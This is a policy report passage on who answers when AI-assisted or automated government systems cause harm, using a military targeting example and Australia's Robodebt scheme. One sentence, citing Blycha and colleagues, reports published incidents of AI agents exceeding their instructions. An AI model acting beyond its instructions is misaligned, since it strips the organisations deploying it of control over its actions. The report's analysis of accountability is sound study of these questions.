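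The woman should get her money back even if nobody deserves blame. If investigators look only for a culprit, she may not get a refund and the agency may keep using the same faulty software.

### Who could have prevented the error?

Suppose targeting software recommends bombing a warehouse because a database lists it as an arms depot, but the warehouse now stores food. At least seven people or offices influenced that recommendation or can still stop the strike.

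| Role | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | When somebody last checked the entry | The entry itself |
| Developer | The model's general weaknesses | The model and its documentation |
| Integrator | How the model, database and map fit together | What the screen shows, such as the entry's date |
| Testing authority | Error rates in the tested conditions | The limits it recommends |
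| Approving official | The test results and the intended use | The permitted uses, the staffing and whether the system runs at all |
| Operator | What the screen shows, and sometimes the original imagery | Whether to question the recommendation |
| Decision-maker | The purpose of the strike and any other evidence from her staff | Whether the strike goes ahead, and often how long staff spend checking |

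The decision-maker has the most authority over the strike, but she may never have seen the test results. The data owner could have prevented the error most easily, perhaps years earlier, but may not know that anyone is planning a strike. The developer may be unable to see how a classified headquarters uses the model.

Courts often decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

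B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. If checking a welfare bill costs $50 and a wrong bill does $4,000 of harm, the check is worth making when more than one bill in 80 is wrong. Courts seldom apply the formula this literally, and it works badly for deaths, but it shows why an agency needs to know its error rate before it decides to skip a check.

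### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the developer and operator of a machine that learns may both lack enough control over it to deserve blame for a particular error. People usually hold an operator responsible for a machine if she knows how it will behave and can control it. But nobody writes a learning machine's rules in full, and its behaviour in a new situation may surprise both its developer and its operator.

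Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it could be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who could not predict what it would do, and pointless to punish the machine.

The argument is weaker for decision support because a person acts on the recommendation. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) insist in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that commanders can't outsource their legal duties to technology and remain responsible for verifying targets. Deciding to use an unpredictable tool can also be blameworthy in itself, like driving a car without testing its brakes.

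Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an organisation that deploys an AI agent can't easily claim to be surprised if the agent exceeds its instructions, because developers have published incidents in which agents did so. In negligence law, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but exactly how it happens need not be. The paper also cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

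These replies show that somebody has a duty to check, but not that somebody is to blame whenever a check fails. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar problem in 1980, long before modern AI. He called it "the problem of many hands", because so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one responsible.

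AI can make this problem worse by involving more parties, including companies outside the chain of command. Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap" when AI agents from different organisations work together. Current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for what it did there. Within one headquarters, officials can mostly close the gap by assigning duties. It is harder to close when a contractor's agent passes work to another company's agent.

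### What must a reasonable commander check?

The law of war judges a commander by what she could reasonably have believed when she ordered an attack, not by how it turned out. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace this standard to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic after the Second World War. He had ordered widespread destruction in northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. The tribunal found that this destruction was not criminal, given the information he had at the time.

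A commander still has to make good use of her information. A UN tribunal held in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, that the test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected excessive civilian casualties. An honest belief is therefore not enough if she ignored obvious evidence against it.

How much she must do to verify the warehouse depends on what is feasible in the time available. With three days to plan, she can have her staff find out when somebody last checked the entry, look at a recent image and search for evidence outside the database. They can also estimate who will be inside and review the expected harm with a legal adviser. If a launcher may fire within minutes, she may have time only to look at live video and question the analyst. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers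 to presume that a normally civilian building, such as a school, is civilian when they are in doubt. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but in 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual.

Better software can raise the standard in practice. Failing to look at a recent image is harder to defend when the image is one click away. Trabucco and Larsen expect AI to increase demands for certainty, which could make some commanders too slow and others too trusting.

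The Pentagon's approval of the system is evidence that the commander's reliance on it was reasonable, but only for the uses and conditions that the approval covered. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later adapted it for targeting. They argue that such a change can require a new legal review. A commander who knows that the approval covered searching for vehicles can't reasonably treat it as proof that the software identifies arms depots.

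Trabucco and Larsen go further, arguing that a commander who has reasonable doubts about a system's reliability must stop using it, even if her superiors have ordered its use. That is a lot to expect of an officer in the middle of a war, and she may never develop such doubts if nobody has given her the error rates. They sensibly recommend that Denmark give its commanders information about each system's training, testing and risks. A headquarters that withholds known problems bears more of the blame.

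A known error rate creates a further difficulty. Suppose 90% of a tool's recommendations are right and a commander approves 100 of them without further checks. She might call each approval reasonable because each target is probably military, but she should expect about ten to be wrong. Neither the Rendulic nor the Galić tribunal had to consider a measured error rate. The most sensible view is that knowing the rate strengthens her duty to check each target, because she knows that unchecked approvals will probably kill civilians.

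Trabucco and Larsen conclude that an Israeli commander could not escape blame for civilian deaths by pointing to a recommendation from Gospel, because officers at several levels authorise each target. Their argument is legally persuasive, even though several approvals don't guarantee that anyone checked the target properly.

Even an unreasonable mistake may not lead to a war crimes conviction, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness. A commander who was merely careless may face discipline or lose her post, but only if the military chooses to act.

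### The moral crumple zone

The person who approves an AI system's recommendation is the easiest to blame when the decision goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from cases including the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

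A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how blame can fall on the person supervising an automated system. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety operator was looking away from the road. The car's software had failed to classify Herzberg consistently, and Uber had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the car was in self-driving mode. US safety investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

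The operator had done something wrong, but it was unfair that only she faced criminal charges, because the company had designed a job in which people were likely to stop paying attention.

The table of roles can be used to check for this in government. If an analyst had 20 seconds for each target and no access to the original imagery, she could not have discovered an outdated entry or changed the workload. Blame should go mainly to those who set the workload and approved the screen. But if she had a clear warning, enough time and the authority to stop, the complexity of the system does little to excuse her.

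### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of accountability because investigators eventually established in public what many of those involved knew. The scheme used automated data matching without modern AI, so nobody could blame an unpredictable neural network. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission into the scheme described a rigid set of business rules that stayed the same until a person changed them.

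Between 2015 and 2019, a program at Australia's Department of Human Services compared tax records with the income welfare recipients reported each fortnight. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, explains that the program divided a person's annual income by 26 and raised a debt if the result didn't match what they had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other half. Her annual income was A$13,000, so the program assumed that she had earned A$500 in every fortnight. She had truthfully reported no earnings while on the benefit. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the program would calculate a debt of

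0.5 × (500 − 100) × 13 = A$2,600,

although she owed nothing.

Even if the tax records were accurate, it was a mistake to treat an annual average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, officials had previously used averaging only rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information. The royal commission found that the new use was inconsistent with social security law. It also called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm, as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

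An Australian Senate committee's 2022 report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The government had pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Other counts are higher. Information Age reported that 526,000 people received debt notices. Families and investigators linked several suicides to the scheme.

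### Who knew that the scheme was unlawful?

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the proposal didn't comply with the law. According to Information Age, Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, knew of that advice but misled Social Services officials while they were preparing a submission to Cabinet in 2015.

Outside checks had little effect. Terry Carney, a law professor and member of Australia's administrative tribunal, ruled in 2017 against debts based on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish such first-level decisions, and the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, so each ruling helped only the person who had complained. Another senior official, Serena Wilson, misled the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, when it examined the scheme that year. The government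 abandoned averaging only after a Federal Court case in late 2019.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had much stronger powers. It heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticised both ministers and officials. She wrote that it was "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the scheme's legality", and found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister, had "allowed cabinet to be misled", as InQueensland (2023) reported.

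She referred Morrison and five officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined to investigate in 2024. The commission said it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could neither impose a sanction nor give victims a remedy, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. The commission's own inspector then found that its head, Paul Brereton, had engaged in misconduct because he had ties to one of the six and had not properly withdrawn from the decision, the Kyabram Free Press reported. The commission reversed its refusal to investigate.

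In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading others, and that the other four people referred to it had not engaged in corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It attributed Morrison's failure to recognise misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that this cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

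The two inquiries disagree about Morrison's conduct, but a finding that a minister was not corrupt doesn't settle whether he asked enough questions. Ministers have to rely on officials for technical and legal advice, but if that reliance excuses every failure, they have a reason not to ask questions. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* makes this criticism and adds that officials on fixed-term contracts may tell ministers what they want to hear.

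### What the victims and officials received

In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). This was in addition to refunds for unlawful debts and the approximately A$112 million that Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records as distributed in 2022. Officials had expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, but it cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

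The claimants alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". But a settlement ends a claim without a trial of each person's conduct, and taxpayers fund the compensation.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson faced prosecution. According to AAP, the anti-corruption commission said there was too little admissible evidence because prosecutors couldn't use key admissions made during its investigation. Forcing officials to answer can reveal what happened but make convictions harder. An inquiry into a failed AI system may face the same trade-off, so whoever sets it up should decide early whether it matters more to find the cause quickly or to prosecute.

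The commission also questioned witnesses in private, partly to protect possible prosecutions. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that public hearings in New South Wales didn't prevent the conviction of several prominent politicians. Robodebt led to compensation and a detailed public account, but few personal consequences. The last major payments came almost seven years after the court case that ended the scheme.

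### What accountability needs when the work is secret

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent letters to people's homes, so victims could complain, compare cases and find lawyers. Someone harmed by a classified system may never learn that software was involved. Investigators with security clearances then have to use records to do much of what victims and reporters did in Australia.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lacked direct evidence of many decisions and had to reconstruct them from emails and briefing papers. One person reading a document a minute would need about eight working years to read everything it obtained. Technical logs would help investigators examine a decision informed by AI, but they also need to know who chose to use the system for that purpose, which test results that person saw, who dismissed a warning and why. An office outside the unit under investigation should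 keep a copy of these records so that the unit can't alter it.

Legal advice belongs in the same record. Australian officials left important advice in draft, which made it easier to ignore. The commission recommended that departments finish draft legal advice within three months or document why they won't.

A named owner gives investigators someone to question, but the owner needs enough authority and money to fix the system. If a captain is the named owner but only a general can switch the system off, the captain can end up taking the blame for harm that only the general had the authority to stop.

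Governments also need to inform legislators and the public without exposing secrets. A classified report to a committee could give error rates by type of target, while a public summary could give the number of decisions audited, how many were wrong, how much harm followed and what the agency changed. The royal commission recommended that calling something a Cabinet document should no longer be enough to keep it confidential, so officials would have to identify a public interest in secrecy. A similar rule would suit AI audits, because publishing an error rate might not help an enemy even if it embarrasses the agency.

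Victims shouldn't have to prove that AI caused the harm to get redress, since the evidence may be classified. A government could compensate people for wrongful harm first and determine later which office was at fault. The Pentagon can already make condolence payments to civilians harmed in its operations without admitting legal liability, but these payments are discretionary, so families aren't entitled to them.

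### Who can investigate?

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside US agencies, are well placed to examine a classified AI system because their staff can hold clearances and obtain internal records. But their independence is limited. The Inspector General Act lets the defence secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that needs sensitive operational or intelligence information, although Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

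Audit offices work for the legislature, which makes them harder for an agency to control. GAO can compare many programmes and return years later to see what has changed, as it did with predictive maintenance. But it can only recommend changes, and it can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. An audit also usually examines a programme, so it may never establish who was at fault for a particular strike.

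Courts can order payment and compel evidence, but state immunity blocks many cases. The US government can't be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many negligent acts by officials, with exceptions for policy choices, wartime combat activities and harm in foreign countries. A lawsuit by the family of someone killed abroad in a mistaken strike would probably fail because of the last two exceptions. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a case brought by the owner of a Sudanese factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, because it considered the decision to strike a political question. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret.

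Suing the supplier is difficult too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. It is uncertain how this defense would apply to a model that a company built for general use and an agency later connected to its own data.

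Contracts can leave further gaps. If a contract makes the government responsible for data and doesn't require the supplier to check it, outdated entries may go unchecked. Contracts can also restrict who sees the model's test results. Before signing, agencies should therefore make sure the contract gives investigators a right to logs, documentation and expert help. Liability for developers may become clearer soon. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging inadequate safeguards during the development and testing of its models.

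Legislative committees can question ministers in public, change the law and cut a system's budget, but they depend on the government for evidence. During Robodebt, ministers refused to give the Senate committee their legal advice, claiming public interest immunity. In the United States, a 2017 law requires the Pentagon to send Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties, but the law doesn't list whether AI contributed among the required details.

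Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine national security work in any federal department, see nearly all classified information, though not Cabinet confidences, and hear certain public complaints. Its recommendations aren't binding, so it relies on ministers or parliament to act on them.

### Assigning duties in advance

Several proposals would settle who has to answer before anything goes wrong.

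| Proposal | Who would have the duty | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | A named person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to find targets or recommend lethal force | Investigators know whom to ask | The person may be too junior or too busy |
| Assaad and Dorsey | Militaries and suppliers at every stage, from planning to use | Catches problems before deployment and when a use changes | Many offices share the duty |
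| Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme | An independent body that audits automated decisions | Can find patterns across thousands of cases | Needs special access to secret systems |
| Blycha and colleagues | An identified legal person registered for every AI system | Works when agents cross between organisations | Untested in practice |

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. Without a limit on the number of targets, naming an accountable person could become a formality. A general accountable for 1,000 engagements in a day couldn't have examined them all, but he would still be responsible for allowing that workload.

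The register that Blycha and colleagues propose would link each agent to an organisation or person and let that owner withdraw the agent's authority. This would help if an agent ordered the wrong supplies through another company's software. It would help less in the warehouse case, where everyone already knows which military ordered the strike and the hard part is finding out why the old entry remained.

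Experts disagree about whether legal reviews of new weapons should cover decision support. Trabucco and Larsen discuss four tests proposed by Klaudia Klonowska. The tests are whether a system could make it harder to obey the law of war, is integral to military decisions, gives commanders information they can act on, and can contribute to harm on the battlefield. Targeting software would probably meet all four. Trabucco and Larsen reply that testing during procurement could address many of her concerns. That would work only if the contract requires lawyers to examine how staff will use the system.

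A workable arrangement would divide responsibility by what each person can know and change. The data owner would answer for the age of each entry, the approving official for the permitted uses and the workload, and the commander for each decision to attack. An independent body with security clearances would audit all three, and the government would compensate victims even if no individual was at fault.

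An agency can test this arrangement before it deploys the system. It could give an outsider with security clearance one recommendation from an exercise and ask her to find out, within a day, where the data came from, who approved the use and who could have stopped the decision. If she can't, the agency should fix its records before deployment.
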